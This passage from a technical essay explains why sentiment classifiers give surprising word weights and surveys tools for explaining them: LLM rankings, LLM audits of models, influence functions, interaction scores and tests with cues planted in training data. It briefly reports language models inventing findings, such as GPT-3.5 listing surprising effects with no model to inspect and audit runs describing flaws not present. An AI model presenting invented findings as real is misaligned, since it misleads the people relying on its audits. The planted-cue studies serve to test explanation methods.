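Other researchers have asked language models more directly which features are unusual. Sato (2025), in *Interestingness First Classifiers*, wanted to build classifiers from unexpected features even at some cost in accuracy. His program shows a language model two features at a time and asks which would make the more interesting rule if it could predict the label alone. It then ranks each feature by its share of wins, known as a Borda score:

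bᵢ = (1/(n − 1)) Σ P(i wins against j)

The sum runs over the other n − 1 features. For predicting whether an office is occupied, humidity ranked above light and carbon dioxide. Light is an obvious predictor, with an accuracy of about 99%, while humidity alone reaches about 85%.

Comparing words in pairs gave more consistent results than asking for the whole ranking at once. Over twenty repetitions of the office task, the average rank correlation between runs (Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical orders) was 0.85 with pairs and 0.62 with whole rankings. Comparing every pair takes more work, since 400 words form 79,800 pairs, but a program can compare a random sample instead.

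The method has a more serious limitation for sentiment words, because its question includes a feature and a label but not the direction of the link between them. A language model would probably rate "problems" as a dull predictor of a review's sentiment, because everybody expects the word to matter, and would rank "zipper" well above it. People are surprised instead by the sign of the weight on "problems". The direction was also the surprising part of one of Sato's own results. His method selected investment losses as an interesting feature in a dataset on incomes, but it became clear only after training that larger losses predict a higher income.

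A high rank doesn't show that a feature is predictive. Some of the features that Sato's method ranked first had no predictive power, which is often why they seemed interesting. Qu and colleagues' comparison starts from words that already have large weights, so it is less prone to this problem.

### Asking for surprises in a whole model

A language model can also examine a trained model and report whatever looks odd. Lengerich, Bordt and colleagues (2023), in *LLMs Understand Glass-Box Models, Discover Surprises, and Suggest Repairs*, did this with generalized additive models, which extend logistic regression by giving each feature a curve instead of a single weight:

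log-odds = b + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + fₙ(xₙ)

The researchers converted each curve into a list of intervals and values, gave the lists to GPT-4 one at a time, asked it to point out abnormal patterns, and then asked for a ranked summary. If every curve is a straight line through zero, the model is an ordinary logistic regression, so the approach would also work for word weights.

GPT-4 examined a model of deaths from pneumonia, trained on the kind of hospital data that produced the asthma rule. It flagged a fall in predicted risk at very high levels of creatinine, a substance that builds up in the blood when the kidneys fail. It suggested that there might be too few such patients to learn from, or that they might receive more aggressive treatment, which is how asthma came to look protective. It also identified negative values for albumin, a blood protein, which comparing signs would not have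 found. Such values are physically impossible and point to errors in the data.

But asking a language model for surprising effects can lead it to invent them. When the researchers described the pneumonia task to GPT-3.5 without giving it a model to interpret, it listed five surprising effects and rated how surprising each was. GPT-4 replied to the same prompt that it had no graphs to interpret. In a follow-up, *Data Science with LLMs and Interpretable Models*, Bordt, Lengerich and colleagues (2024) swapped the values for men and women in a model of survival on the Titanic. GPT-4 correctly described the altered model, in which men were more likely to survive, and called the finding counterintuitive. This suggests that it was using the altered values and not just recalling facts about the disaster. Bordt and colleagues still advise treating such answers as hypotheses for experts to verify.

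In the most thorough test of this approach, *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model through queries*, Liu and Yang (2026) trained eight models to predict the outcome of a stroke and made 24 copies with one planted flaw each. In eight copies, the flaw was a reversed risk factor, so that old age, for example, lowered the predicted risk of death. GPT-6 Astra could see only the models' predictions for patients that it made up. It examined each copy three times and found the planted flaw in 69 of the 72 runs, listing it first in 68. The three failures were all on the copy with the weakest reversed factor.

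The audits also produced many false alarms. The researchers could check 1,089 of the reported problems, and 60% of those failed a test they had set in advance. Most of the failures were real irregularities too small to pass, but 15% of the 1,089 reports described something the researchers could not find in the model. Twenty-one of 24 runs on models without a planted flaw reported at least one problem. GPT-6 Astra also listed 601 relationships that a doctor would not expect, but only 11% of them held in later patients, compared with 6% of randomly chosen pairs of features. The stroke models had learned from fewer than 12,000 patients, so much of what looked surprising in them was probably noise. The Amazon classifiers learned from far more examples, so surprising associations in them should hold more often.

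Liu and Yang wrote a simple script for comparison, and it found all 24 flaws. It had an advantage because they knew what kinds of flaw to look for. To find the reversed factors, the script checked ten factors known to worsen the outcome of a stroke and reported any that lowered the predicted risk. Qu and colleagues made the same comparison for words, using BART's estimates instead of medical knowledge. Once the expected directions are written down, a few lines of code can find every weight that contradicts them, so a language model is needed only when no such list exists.

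## Explaining a weight from the training reviews

After a detector flags the positive weight on "problems", a user still needs to know why the word has that weight. The explanation is in the training reviews, because training computes every weight from them. Qu and colleagues built three tools that use these reviews: a pie chart, a sample of reviews and a list of short phrases. All three cover both labels, so a user sees how "problems" is used in positive and negative reviews and has to decide which use explains the weight.

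### The pie chart

The chart shows a word's label distribution. For "problems" in the first invented corpus, 71% of the circle would be positive. This is consistent with the word's positive weight but does not explain it.

For some words, the chart would contradict the weight, because it shows a marginal association instead of a conditional one. In the refund example, most reviews containing "prompt" are negative, so a user who saw the chart would expect a negative weight and might conclude from the positive weight that the classifier was broken.

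A share of 71% also needs to be compared with the share of positive reviews in the whole collection. Half of the Amazon training reviews are positive, so 71% is well above average. If a shop trained a classifier on all its reviews as they came in, and 80% were positive, the same 71% would make the word a mild sign of a complaint. A second chart for the whole collection would let readers make this comparison. The number of reviews matters too, since 5 positive reviews out of 7 produce the same chart as 5,000 out of 7,000.

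### Fifty reviews

The second tool shows 25 positive and 25 negative reviews, drawn at random from the training reviews that contain the word. These provide context that the chart lacks. In the invented corpus, about 22 of the 25 positive reviews would contain a negator as well as "problems", compared with about 6 of the 25 negative ones. A patient reader could work out why the weight is positive by comparing the two sets.

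However, equal numbers of positive and negative reviews hide how common each label is. A word that occurs almost only in complaints still gets 25 positive reviews, which makes the two uses look equally important. The sample can also miss rarer uses. If 5% of the positive reviews use a word in a particular way, a sample of 25 has a 28% chance of containing no example of it. The user also has to read and summarise up to fifty reviews for one word.

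### Contextual patterns

The third tool does some of that summarising. It lists contextual patterns, short phrases from the training reviews that contain the word and make its sentiment clear. The program of Qu and colleagues finds them separately for each label:

1. Collect the training reviews that have the label and contain the word.
2. In each review, start at the word and build longer phrases by adding the words next to it, up to five on the left and five on the right.
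3. Use BART, the zero-shot classifier from the detection step, to estimate the probability that each phrase conveys the label.
4. Keep the shortest phrase with a probability above 0.8 as a candidate. A review without such a phrase contributes nothing.
5. Select the most frequent candidate.
6. Add further candidates one at a time, preferring those that are frequent and differ in meaning from the phrases already selected.

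The interface shows up to five patterns for each label, with three sample reviews for each. The search takes a lot of computation because up to 35 different phrases surround each occurrence of a word.

For "problems", the search might go as follows. Qu and colleagues published the four candidate patterns, but the other two phrases and all the probabilities are invented.

| Label | Phrase | Probability of that label | Result |
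|---|---|---|---|
| positive | more problems | 0.03 | too low |
| positive | no more problems | 0.94 | candidate |
| positive | any problems | 0.10 | too low |
| positive | without any problems | 0.95 | candidate |
| negative | problems with | 0.96 | candidate |
| negative | problems since | 0.93 | candidate |

In the positive reviews, the search has to extend the phrase until it includes the negator, which provides the context a puzzled user needs. In the negative reviews, the search stops after one extra word because "problems" sounds negative by itself. The negative patterns for a paradoxical word with a positive weight therefore add little to what the user already believed.

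Stopping early can also cause errors. Suppose a one-star review includes "no problems with delivery". "Problems with" already passes the threshold, so the program can count the review as an example of that pattern, even though the customer was praising the delivery.

### Choosing phrases that differ

Without step 6, the five most frequent candidates might all be versions of "no more problems". Qu and colleagues based this step on maximal marginal relevance (MMR), a method for ranking search results that Carbonell and Goldstein (1998) introduced in *The Use of MMR, Diversity-Based Reranking for Reordering Documents and Producing Summaries*. A search engine that ranks documents only by relevance may return ten copies of the same news story. MMR instead picks documents one at a time, and each time it takes the document D with the highest value of

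λ · sim₁(D, Q) − (1 − λ) · max sim₂(D, D′)

Here Q is the user's query, sim₁ measures how relevant D is to it, and sim₂ measures how similar D is to another document. The maximum is taken over the documents D′ already picked, so only the one most similar to D counts. With λ = 1, the method gives the ordinary ranking by relevance, and with λ = 0 it ranks only by variety. Carbonell and Goldstein suggest starting a search with λ at about 0.3 to get an overview, then narrowing the query and raising λ to about 0.7.

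Patterns have no query, so frequency takes the place of relevance. Qu and colleagues measure the similarity of two phrases with a neural network that turns each phrase into a list of numbers. They do not give a formula or a value for λ, but a direct adaptation would score each remaining phrase p by

λ · f(p) − (1 − λ) · max sim(p, q)

where f(p) is the frequency of p relative to the most frequent phrase, and q runs over the phrases already selected. With λ = 0.5 and invented numbers, the second choice for "problems" looks like this:

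| Candidate | Relative frequency | Similarity to "no more problems" | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| no more problems | 1.00 | – | selected first |
| no further problems | 0.80 | 0.95 | −0.075 |
| without any problems | 0.70 | 0.60 | +0.050 |
| fixed my problems | 0.30 | 0.50 | −0.100 |

"Without any problems" comes second, although "no further problems" is more frequent, because it is less like the first choice.

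Because the method favors varied examples, its list covers the ways people use the word but doesn't show how often they use it in each way. If reviewers express one common use in many different wordings, the method shows only a few of them and gives the remaining places to rarer uses.

### What the patterns leave out

Showing the number of reviews behind each pattern would partly correct this. Of the interfaces that Qu and colleagues tested, only the one that combined patterns with the chart did this. Without the numbers, a user who sees "5 star" on one side and "one star" on the other cannot tell which use is more common. The numbers can also mislead, because the count for "no more problems" leaves out every review that says "no further problems". Adding up the counts of similar phrases before displaying them would show more accurately how common each use is.

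Some reasons for a weight do not appear in any phrase. For "fit", the program can quote complaints, and probably some praise such as "perfect fit", but no quote can show that satisfied buyers tend not to mention fit. The chart is more useful for words like this because it shows that most mentions are complaints, though the user still has to work out why.

The patterns can also mislead users about how the classifier works. The classifier uses the same weight for "problems" in "no more problems" and "problems with", and it may not even receive the word "no". But a user who reads "no more problems" as the reason for the positive weight may assume that the classifier recognises the phrase and treats "problems with" differently.

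More generally, BART selects the phrases, but a different program learned the weight. A high probability from BART means the phrase sounds positive or negative, which is useful for a human reader, but it doesn't show that reviews with this phrase made the weight positive. Even closely related models can respond to different cues. Ravuru and Srivastava trained two neural models, BERT and RoBERTa, to judge whether one sentence follows from another, and tested ten cues that were associated with the answers in the training data. When they edited the cues out of the texts, BERT's predictions changed in the expected direction for nine of the ten cues, but RoBERTa's for only six.

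For a logistic regression, a developer can test an explanation by removing the reviews that contain the suspected phrase and retraining the model. In the invented corpus, 90 positive reviews contain both "problems" and a negator. With an L2 penalty of λ = 1, the two-word classifier gives "problems" a weight of +1.30 when trained on all the data and about −1.4 when trained without those 90 reviews. This is strong evidence that "no problems" explains the positive sign.

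### Influence functions

Testing a phrase this way requires someone to think of the phrase first. Training data attribution needs no such guess because it estimates how much each training example contributed to a model's behaviour. The most direct method would be to retrain the model repeatedly, leaving out a different example each time, but *Revisiting Data Attribution for Influence Functions* (2025) calls this typically infeasible. For one Amazon classifier, it would mean training the model 200,000 times.

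Influence functions, which come from statistics, estimate the result without any retraining. Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, give the usual formula for the influence of a training example z on the prediction for a new text z′:

I(z, z′) = ∇L(z′)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z)

L is the loss, the error that training minimises. Its gradient, ∇L(z), shows how the loss on z changes with each weight. The Hessian, H, measures how sharply the average loss curves around the trained weights. Multiplying ∇L(z) by H⁻¹ gives the direction the weights would move if z had counted for slightly less in training, and ∇L(z′) converts that movement into a change in the loss on the new text.

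The formula concerns a single prediction, but a user who is puzzled by "problems" is asking about a weight. The method can be adapted, since *Concept Influence* (2026) defines influence for any behaviour of the model that is a differentiable function of its weights. A single weight is the simplest such function. For logistic regression, removing a review with features x, label y and predicted probability p changes the weight of word j by approximately

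−(y − p) · [H⁻¹x]ⱼ

with H now summed over all the reviews and including the penalty. The effect is large if the prediction for the review was badly wrong.

A related method gives an exact breakdown. Yeh, Kim and colleagues (2018), in *Representer Point Selection for Explaining Deep Neural Networks*, prove that with an L2 penalty, the weights in the last layer of a network are a sum over the training examples. A logistic regression has only one layer, and with the penalty used here the sum is

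wⱼ = (1/λ) Σ (y − p)xⱼ

Only reviews that contain the word contribute, because xⱼ is zero for all others. These are the results of both methods for the two-word classifier with λ = 1:

| Reviews with "problems" | Number | Change in the weight if one is removed | Term in the sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| positive, with a negator | 90 | −0.011 | +0.344 |
| positive, no negator | 10 | −0.006 | +0.174 |
| negative, with a negator | 10 | +0.022 | −0.656 |
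| negative, no negator | 30 | +0.031 | −0.826 |

Both methods identify the 90 "no problems" reviews as the main support for the positive weight. Each supports it about twice as much as a positive review without a negator. But the most influential individual reviews are the 30 plain complaints, which pull the weight down. The classifier predicts that a review with "problems" is positive, so it makes a large error on each complaint. A tool that ranked reviews by the size of their influence, regardless of direction, would list these complaints first, even though they don't explain why the weight is positive.

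The terms in the sum are also hard to read as shares of the weight. The 100 reviews with a negator add 24.4 and the 40 without one subtract 23.1, leaving a weight of 1.3. With a weaker penalty, both totals would be much larger, but the weight would hardly change. The terms are useful for ranking reviews, but telling a user that one group contributed 24.4 to a weight of 1.3 would probably add to their confusion.

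A different problem with influence functions is that they describe small changes. Adding up the estimates for the 90 "no problems" reviews predicts that the weight would fall by about 1.0 without them, to +0.3. Retraining without them gives −1.4, because removing each review makes the remaining ones more important. Sindlinger and colleagues list missed group effects among the known weaknesses of leaving out one example at a time. For a surprising word, the group matters most, because no single review determines the sign of a common word's weight.

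### How many reviews would reverse the sign?

Another approach is to find how many training reviews would have to be removed to change the result. Yang, Jain and Wallace (2023) did this for individual predictions in *How Many and Which Training Points Would Need to be Removed*. Their program uses influence functions to choose a set of training texts, updates the model as if they were gone, and then looks for a smaller set among them. With a logistic regression on word counts, it found a set for 78% of the film reviews they tested. The sets contained 151 reviews on average, and retraining without the set almost always reversed the prediction.

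In one case, a single training review was decisive. The classifier had wrongly labelled as negative a review that praised a film for rising above its "sex drugs and show tunes plot". The training review complained about a muddle of "sex psychology drugs and philosophy". The two reviews have little in common except the words "sex" and "drugs". A user who sees them side by side can understand the mistake at once and has a good argument for disputing the prediction.

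The same question applies to the sign of a weight. *An Automatic Finite-Sample Robustness Metric* (2020) found that, in published economics studies, dropping less than 1% of the data could often reverse the sign of an estimated effect, even when the estimate was very precise by standard tests. In the invented corpus, removing 67 of the "no problems" reviews is enough to make the weight on "problems" negative. Those 67 reviews are 3.4% of the corpus, but 48% of the reviews that contain "problems".

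The second percentage is more informative for words. Deleting the few positive reviews that contain a rare word can reverse the sign of its weight, and those reviews are always a tiny part of the collection. A sign that depends on nearly half of the reviews with the word reflects a common habit among reviewers, but the user has reason to distrust one that depends on three reviews out of a hundred.

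### Influence in neural classifiers

Influence functions assume that training has reached the single best set of weights. This is true of a penalised logistic regression but usually not of a neural network. To test whether the method still works on neural networks, Han, Wallace and Tsvetkov (2020), in *Explaining Black Box Predictions and Unveiling Data Artifacts through Influence Functions*, trained BERT on 10,000 short film reviews and calculated the influence of each on the predictions for 50 others. For each prediction, they then removed the 1,000 training reviews that most supported it and retrained the classifier. Its confidence fell by 6.0% on average, compared with 1.7% when they removed 1,000 reviews at random. The estimates therefore help identify the reviews that support a prediction, although the effect is modest for removing 1,000 reviews chosen for their influence.

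Han and colleagues also compared influence with a method that scores the words in the text itself. When they deleted the highest-scoring word from a review, 65% of its most influential training examples stayed the same, compared with 84% when they deleted a word with a middling score. They concluded that the two methods largely agree for sentiment and that the simpler word scores may be sufficient. But the comparison also suggests a way to examine the effect of one word in a neural classifier, where no single weight represents it. A user could delete "problems" from a review and see which training reviews are no longer among the most influential.

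Each new text took about ten minutes of computing. The list also needs careful interpretation. Han and colleagues stress that if a model relies on a cue, its influential examples should contain the cue, but finding the cue there does not prove that the model relies on it.

Sindlinger and colleagues ran a stricter test on language models. They removed every training sentence with a certain property, such as a reflexive pronoun like "himself", and trained a second model on the rest. This let them check that the first model had learned the property from the removed sentences. They then tested whether three versions of influence functions could find those sentences. The examples the methods ranked highest were relevant on average, but did not always have the property. A list of influential reviews for a text with "no problems" could likewise include reviews about something else the text mentions.

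Influence scores apply to whole examples, so a long review may have a high score because of "problems" or any other word in it, and the user has to guess which. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) addresses this for images by highlighting the parts of a training picture that mattered for a prediction. An equivalent for text would mark phrases in the training reviews. The result might look like a list of contextual patterns, but the trained model, rather than BART, would have determined the phrases.

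Tracing a word to its reviews is most useful when few reviews are responsible. *Short-circuiting Shortcuts* (2025) planted actors' names in the training data of a sentiment classifier, some only in positive reviews and others only in negative ones. With names in 0.3% of the training reviews, accuracy on negative test reviews fell from 70% to 33% when they contained a name from the positive group. With names in 1%, the classifier mislabelled every review containing a name that had been planted in reviews of the opposite sentiment. A developer who traced such a name to the training reviews would find a small set to inspect or delete.

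For a common word like "problems", the individual reviews matter less than the phrases they share, and contextual patterns are much easier to read than a ranking of 200,000 reviews. A developer could combine the two approaches by grouping the reviews by pattern and retraining the logistic regression without each group. The user would see how many reviews contain a phrase like "no more problems" and what the weight on "problems" would be without those reviews.

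## Neural classifiers and combinations of words

The phrase "no more problems" can explain the weight on "problems" to a user, but the Amazon classifiers cannot recognise the phrase because they process each word separately. Many neural classifiers can, and they handle "no problems" correctly. Their explanations can still be counterintuitive, because popular explanation methods give each word one score. "Problems" can get a positive score even if the classifier treats it as a complaint everywhere except after a negation.

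### How context changes a word

A transformer, the kind of neural network behind BERT, BART and most current language models, starts by turning each word into a vector, a list of numbers that also encodes the word's position. At this stage, "problems" has almost the same vector in every review. Each layer of the network then updates every vector with information from the other words. In simplified form, the new vector for word i is

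xᵢ′ = xᵢ + Σ aᵢⱼVxⱼ

The sum runs over all words j in the text, V is a matrix learned in training, and the attention weights aᵢⱼ add up to 1 for each word i. The network calculates these weights from the word vectors, so a "no" just before "problems" can get a large weight. After several layers, the vector for "problems" in "no problems" can be very different from the one in "problems since". The last layer turns the result into log-odds, much as logistic regression does, and the same word can raise the log-odds in one phrase and lower them in the other.

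Some neural networks learn how words combine better than others. Janizek, Sturmfels and Lee (2020), in *Explaining Explanations*, compared two networks on the sentence "this movie was not bad". DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, labelled it positive with 98.2% confidence. A convolutional network, which looks for patterns in short runs of words, labelled it negative with 97.6% confidence. DistilBERT classified about 91% of the validation sentences correctly, and the convolutional network 82%. DistilBERT had also learned from a large amount of general text before its sentiment training, so network design may not be the main reason for the gap.

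### Why one score per word can mislead

Suppose that a neural classifier has learned the first invented corpus exactly. Its log-odds are +0.34 for a review with neither word, −0.83 with only a negator, −1.10 with only "problems" and +2.20 with both. There are at least three reasonable ways to score the words in a review that contains "no problems":

| Method | "no" | "problems" |
|---|---|---|
| add the word to a review with neither | −1.17 | −1.44 |
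| average over both orders of adding the words | +1.06 | +0.80 |
| remove the word from the review with both | +3.30 | +3.03 |

The averages in the middle row are Shapley values, which come from game theory and underlie SHAP, a popular explanation method. Their advantage is that they add up to the whole change in log-odds, from +0.34 to +2.20. But they split the joint effect of "no problems" equally between the two words, and for "problems" this half outweighs the word's negative effect by itself.

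The same thing happens with real classifiers. *SPEX* (Kang, Butler and colleagues, 2025) gives the example "Her acting never fails to impress". Methods that give each word a single score mark both "never" and "fails" as positive. The classifier's output turns negative when "never" is masked out, so it doesn't treat "fails" as praise in general, but a user who sees only the highlighted words could easily think it does.

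### Measuring what two words do together

An interaction score measures how far the joint effect of two words differs from the sum of their separate effects. With f as the log-odds, the formula for words a and b is

I(a, b) = f(both) − f(a only) − f(b only) + f(neither)

For "no problems", this gives 2.20 + 0.83 + 1.10 + 0.34 = 4.47, which is also the weight of the pair feature in the pair classifier. The odds of a positive label are therefore about 87 times what the two separate effects would predict. In a logistic regression on single words, every interaction in log-odds is zero because the classifier only adds the words' separate contributions.

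A neural classifier may never have processed the same review without "no" or "problems", so an explanation method has to construct these cases. Janizek and colleagues' approach builds on integrated gradients, a method that moves gradually from an uninformative baseline x′ to the actual text x and adds up the effect of each word along the way:

φᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − xᵢ′) ∫₀¹ ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

Janizek and colleagues apply this procedure a second time, to the score φᵢ itself, to find how much word j contributed to the score of word i:

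Γᵢⱼ(x) = φⱼ(φᵢ(x))

The method is called Integrated Hessians. Its scores add up to the difference between the output for the text and the output for the baseline, and Γᵢᵢ is what remains of word i's attribution after its interactions with other words are subtracted.

For the pair classifier, integrated gradients and Shapley values both give +1.06 to "no" and +0.80 to "problems". Integrated Hessians gives −0.05 to "no", −0.32 to "problems", and +1.12 to the pair in each of its two orders. "Problems" is therefore negative again, and the combination gets the credit for the positive label. The pair's +1.12 is a quarter of 4.47 because the two measures divide the joint effect differently, so interaction scores from different methods are not directly comparable.

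Janizek and colleagues found a positive interaction between "not" and "bad" in DistilBERT for the sentence "this movie was not bad". The convolutional network had mostly negative interactions, such as those between "movie" and "not" and between "movie" and "bad". In another review, DistilBERT gave "painfully" a negative score but a large positive interaction with "funny". These examples illustrate the method but do not show how often it finds a sensible explanation. The researchers tested the method quantitatively on simulated data, where they knew the true interactions, and it found them better than most alternatives did.

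Two words can interact positively even when neither reverses the other. Janizek and colleagues also found positive interactions among several negative adjectives that described the same film. Suppose "dull" and "lifeless" each lower the log-odds by 2, but together lower them by only 3. The interaction is then −3 + 2 + 2 = +1, although the review is thoroughly negative, because the second adjective adds less than the first. To distinguish this case from a reversal such as "no problems", a user needs each word's separate effect as well as the interaction.

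Interaction scores also do not reveal suppressor variables. Haufe and colleagues list SHAP, LIME, integrated gradients and counterfactual explanations as methods that can assign importance to features unrelated to the label. In their simplest example, X₁ = Y − X₂, where X₂ is independent of the label Y. The best classifier adds X₁ and X₂, which recovers Y exactly. X₂ is useful only because it is related to X₁ in the data, but their interaction in the classifier is zero because the classifier only adds them.

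### Larger groups of words

A 100-word review contains 4,950 pairs of words and about 79 million groups of up to five words. Testing every group is impossible, but Kang and colleagues' method, SPEX, relies on the observation that only a few usually matter. It masks many different sets of words, records the classifier's output each time, and looks for a short list of groups that reproduces these outputs through the formula

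f(S) = Σ (−1)^|S∩T| F(T)

Here S is the set of words left in place, the sum runs over groups T, and F(T) is the strength of group T. With only two words, the strength of the pair is a quarter of the interaction score above. The method chooses its masks with an error-correcting code, the kind used to recover messages from noisy channels. This lets it find the strong groups without testing each one.

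This still takes about 20,000 runs of the classifier for a text of 100 words. In *ProxySPEX*, Butler, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) reduced the number about tenfold after noticing that strong groups usually contain smaller strong groups. In 20 samples each from a sentiment task and an image-captioning task, more than 80% of the groups formed by dropping one word from a strong group were also strong. Because small decision trees are good at learning nested combinations, their program trains a set of them to imitate the classifier on masked texts and then extracts the interactions from the trees.

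Butler and colleagues compared methods of explaining DistilBERT's classifications of film reviews of 256 to 512 words. They masked random words and measured how much of the resulting variation in the classifier's output each explanation could predict. As they added more masked texts, the best method that gave each word a single score stopped improving, while the method that included interactions between words continued to improve. Combinations of words therefore matter to DistilBERT's predictions, even though most film reviews contain plenty of plain sentiment words.

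For short sentiment texts, pairs of words may be enough. Kang and colleagues tested how well each method identified the parts of a text whose removal changes the model's output most. Each text had 32 to 63 parts, which were words in the sentiment task and sentences in one of two question-answering tasks. Their method beat all others on both question-answering tasks, but on sentiment it did only about as well as methods limited to pairs.

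The explanations are not easy to read. Butler and colleagues needed about 200 terms to describe a classifier's behaviour on a single text without losing accuracy. Kang and colleagues warn that going through interactions by hand can be slow, and *Not All Interpretation Methods Are Created Equal* (2026) concludes that complex combinations of words remain hard for researchers to interpret. The explanations are also local, each covering a single text. Explaining how a classifier generally treats "problems" would require repeating the analysis for many reviews. At the highest setting that Butler and colleagues tested, one 300-word review takes about 20,000 runs.

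### Where pairs are not enough

Qu and colleagues object that pairs of words resolve only simple cases such as negation. Some methods can analyze larger groups, but whether these resolve the harder cases depends on why a word has its surprising weight.

To test this on "fit", suppose it takes the place of "problems" in the first invented corpus. The reviews without the word stay the same. Of those with "fit" and no negator, 60 are positive and 100 negative, and of those with "fit" and a negator, 10 are positive and 190 negative. Logistic regression then gives these weights:

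| Word | Weight as the only feature | Weight with negator and pair features | Weight on the pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| problems | +0.98 | −1.44 | +4.47 |
| fit | −1.36 | −0.85 | −1.26 |

Adding the pair of negator and word gives "problems" the expected negative weight. For "fit", the pair accounts for complaints like "doesn't fit", but the word keeps a negative weight even in reviews without a negator. Larger groups, such as "too small to fit", could explain some of that weight. But if satisfied buyers rarely mention fit, mentioning it at all is a mild sign of a complaint. That sign depends on the reviews that do not contain the word, so no combination of words within a single review can reveal it. Qu and colleagues are right about "fit", but group size is not the main obstacle.

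In "5 minutes to install", none of the words is clearly favourable alone, so an interaction score could show that the combination is. In "broke within minutes", however, "broke" is strongly negative by itself. If "broke" lowers the log-odds by 3, adding "minutes" lowers them by another 0.2, and "minutes" alone has no effect, the interaction is only −0.2. A logistic regression without "broke" among its features would give "minutes" a negative weight because the two words occur together. An interaction score for a classifier that uses both words does not measure this correlation in the data.

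### Can explanations find a planted cue?

Nobody knows for certain which words a neural classifier uses, so it is hard to check whether an explanation is right. Researchers address this by planting a cue in the training data. In *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021) inserted artificial words into copies of training texts and set the labels according to these words. They trained classifiers on the original and altered texts together, then tested them on texts where only the artificial words predicted the label. These classifiers were right almost 100% of the time, compared with 50% for classifiers trained without the altered texts. The planted words must therefore have determined the predictions.

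Bastings and colleagues used three kinds of cue: a single word, a word that counts only if a second word is also present, and a pair of words whose order determines the label. The last two resemble real cues in film reviews. They cite earlier findings that BERT classifiers largely ignore the rest of a review if it contains a rating such as "3 out of 10", although "3" alone does not indicate sentiment.

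The table shows the share of planted words that each method ranked at the top for BERT and SST-2, a collection of short film-review sentences. It uses one of the better versions of each method.

| Method | Single word | Word in context | Ordered pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| size of the gradient | 0.99 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| LIME | 0.98 | 0.88 | 0.77 |
| integrated gradients | 0.71 | 0.58 | 0.71 |
| gradient times input | 0.29 | 0.58 | 0.31 |

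The gradient measures how sensitive the output is to small changes in a word's vector. Ranking words by gradient size worked best for BERT, but for the LSTM, an older type of network, it found only about half of the words in the two-word cues. Gradient times input did better for the LSTM on SST-2, with scores of 0.76 and 0.92. A method that works for one classifier can therefore fail for another. In one SST-2 sentence, gradient size ranked "eastwood" as the most important word, while LIME and gradient times input ranked it last.

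The winning method is seriously limited for explaining surprising words because the size of a gradient has no sign. It can show that "problems" mattered to a prediction, but not whether the word counted for or against the product, which is what puzzles people about it. A list of important words also does not show when two words affect the prediction only together or only in one order.

Bastings and colleagues planted cues that never contradicted the label, which made them easier to learn than most real words. *Short-circuiting Shortcuts* found that weaker cues also affect a classifier. Actors' names had a clear effect when they occurred in only 0.1% of the training reviews, and names that sometimes appeared with the opposite label still had an effect. A neural classifier can therefore learn to link a name with a sentiment even though it reads words in context.

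Newer work has not settled which scores to trust. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) scored the internal features of a language model used for SST-2. Two gradient-based methods agreed closely with each other but only moderately with SHAP. *Which Modality Decides?* (2026) tested a different method on classifiers that use both images and text. The method flags predictions whose reliance on each source differs from the classifier's usual pattern. It caught every prediction driven by a planted image cue and 73.8% of those driven by a planted line of text, with no false alarms in a small test.

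### Editing a cue out of the text

Planted cues test an explanation method, but a developer also needs to find cues that nobody planted. Ravuru and Srivastava built UNMASK, a program that looks for such cues and then checks whether a classifier depends on them. It works in four steps:

1. A language model, GPT-4o, looks at small batches of training texts without their labels and proposes superficial patterns. It writes each pattern as a short piece of code, for example a rule that is true if a review contains "superb", "excellent" or "wonderful".
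2. The program runs every rule on 5,000 training texts and tests its association with the labels. A rule must pass in one part of the data and again in a separate part, with an odds ratio of at least 1.5 each time. (The odds ratio is the odds of the label with the cue divided by the odds without it.) The program keeps the ten best rules.
3. It checks whether the classifier predicts the associated label too often when the cue is present but the true label is different.
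4. GPT-4o rewrites texts to remove the cue but keep the label. The rule confirms that the cue is gone, and a second language model judges the label of the new text. The cue counts as exploited if the probability of its label falls significantly and by more than three percentage points on average.

In natural language inference, the edits had clear effects. Removing negation words from the second sentence, for instance, lowered the predicted probability of "contradiction" by about 8 points. For sentiment, Ravuru and Srivastava tested BERT on SST-2 and on IMDB, a collection of longer film reviews:

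| | SST-2 | IMDB |
|---|---|---|
| Cues that passed the statistical filter | 10 | 10 |
| Mean odds ratio | 4.94 | 5.14 |
| Cues with enough examples to test | 5 | 8 |
| Cues that BERT exploited | 0 | 0 |
| Mean change in probability (points) | −0.26 | −0.67 |

Ravuru and Srivastava expected this result. In their view, words like "terrible" correlate with the label because they express the sentiment being classified, whereas a negation word in an inference task has no necessary connection with the answer. They conclude that the test correctly rejects cues that are not shortcuts.

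But BERT's predictions may still depend on these words. The edited review must remain negative, so if GPT-4o removes "terrible", it has to express the same judgement another way. It is told not to use a near-synonym, but it can still turn "a terrible film" into "a film I regret watching". If BERT has learned that both phrases are negative, its prediction stays the same, however much the original prediction depended on "terrible". The test therefore detects only dependence on a word beyond what the word contributes to the review's meaning.

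Two other results support this alternative. When Ravuru and Srivastava erased the information associated with the eight IMDB cues from BERT's internal representation, accuracy fell from 92% to 72%. The erasure was much broader than deleting a few words, but the drop suggests that BERT uses what these words express. In a test on toxic comments, removing insults such as "idiot" and "stupid" lowered BERT's probability of "toxic" by about 67 points. Insults express toxicity as directly as "terrible" expresses a bad opinion, so if the researchers' explanation were right, removing them should also have had little effect. A more likely reason for the difference is that reviewers can condemn a film in many ways, while a comment without its insult is harder to recognise as toxic.

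The sentiment test also used only one model and one random seed. BERT and RoBERTa relied on partly different cues in the inference task, so another model might give a different result for sentiment. A human reviewer found that 94 of 100 edited texts had kept their label, but those texts came from the inference and toxicity tasks.

Nearly all the cues were ordinary sentiment words with the expected label. The closest to an exception is a rule linking "favorite" in a negative context to positive IMDB reviews. Its code treats the letters "no" anywhere in the text as a negative context, even inside "know", so almost any long review meets that condition and the rule mainly detects "favorite".

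A developer could test "problems" with the same kind of edit, changing "no problems so far" to "it has worked so far" and "problems since May" to "it has failed since May". If a neural classifier treated "problems" as praise regardless of context, both edits would lower its predicted probability of a positive review. If it responded only to the meaning of each phrase, neither edit should change that probability much.

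### Models that work from a prompt

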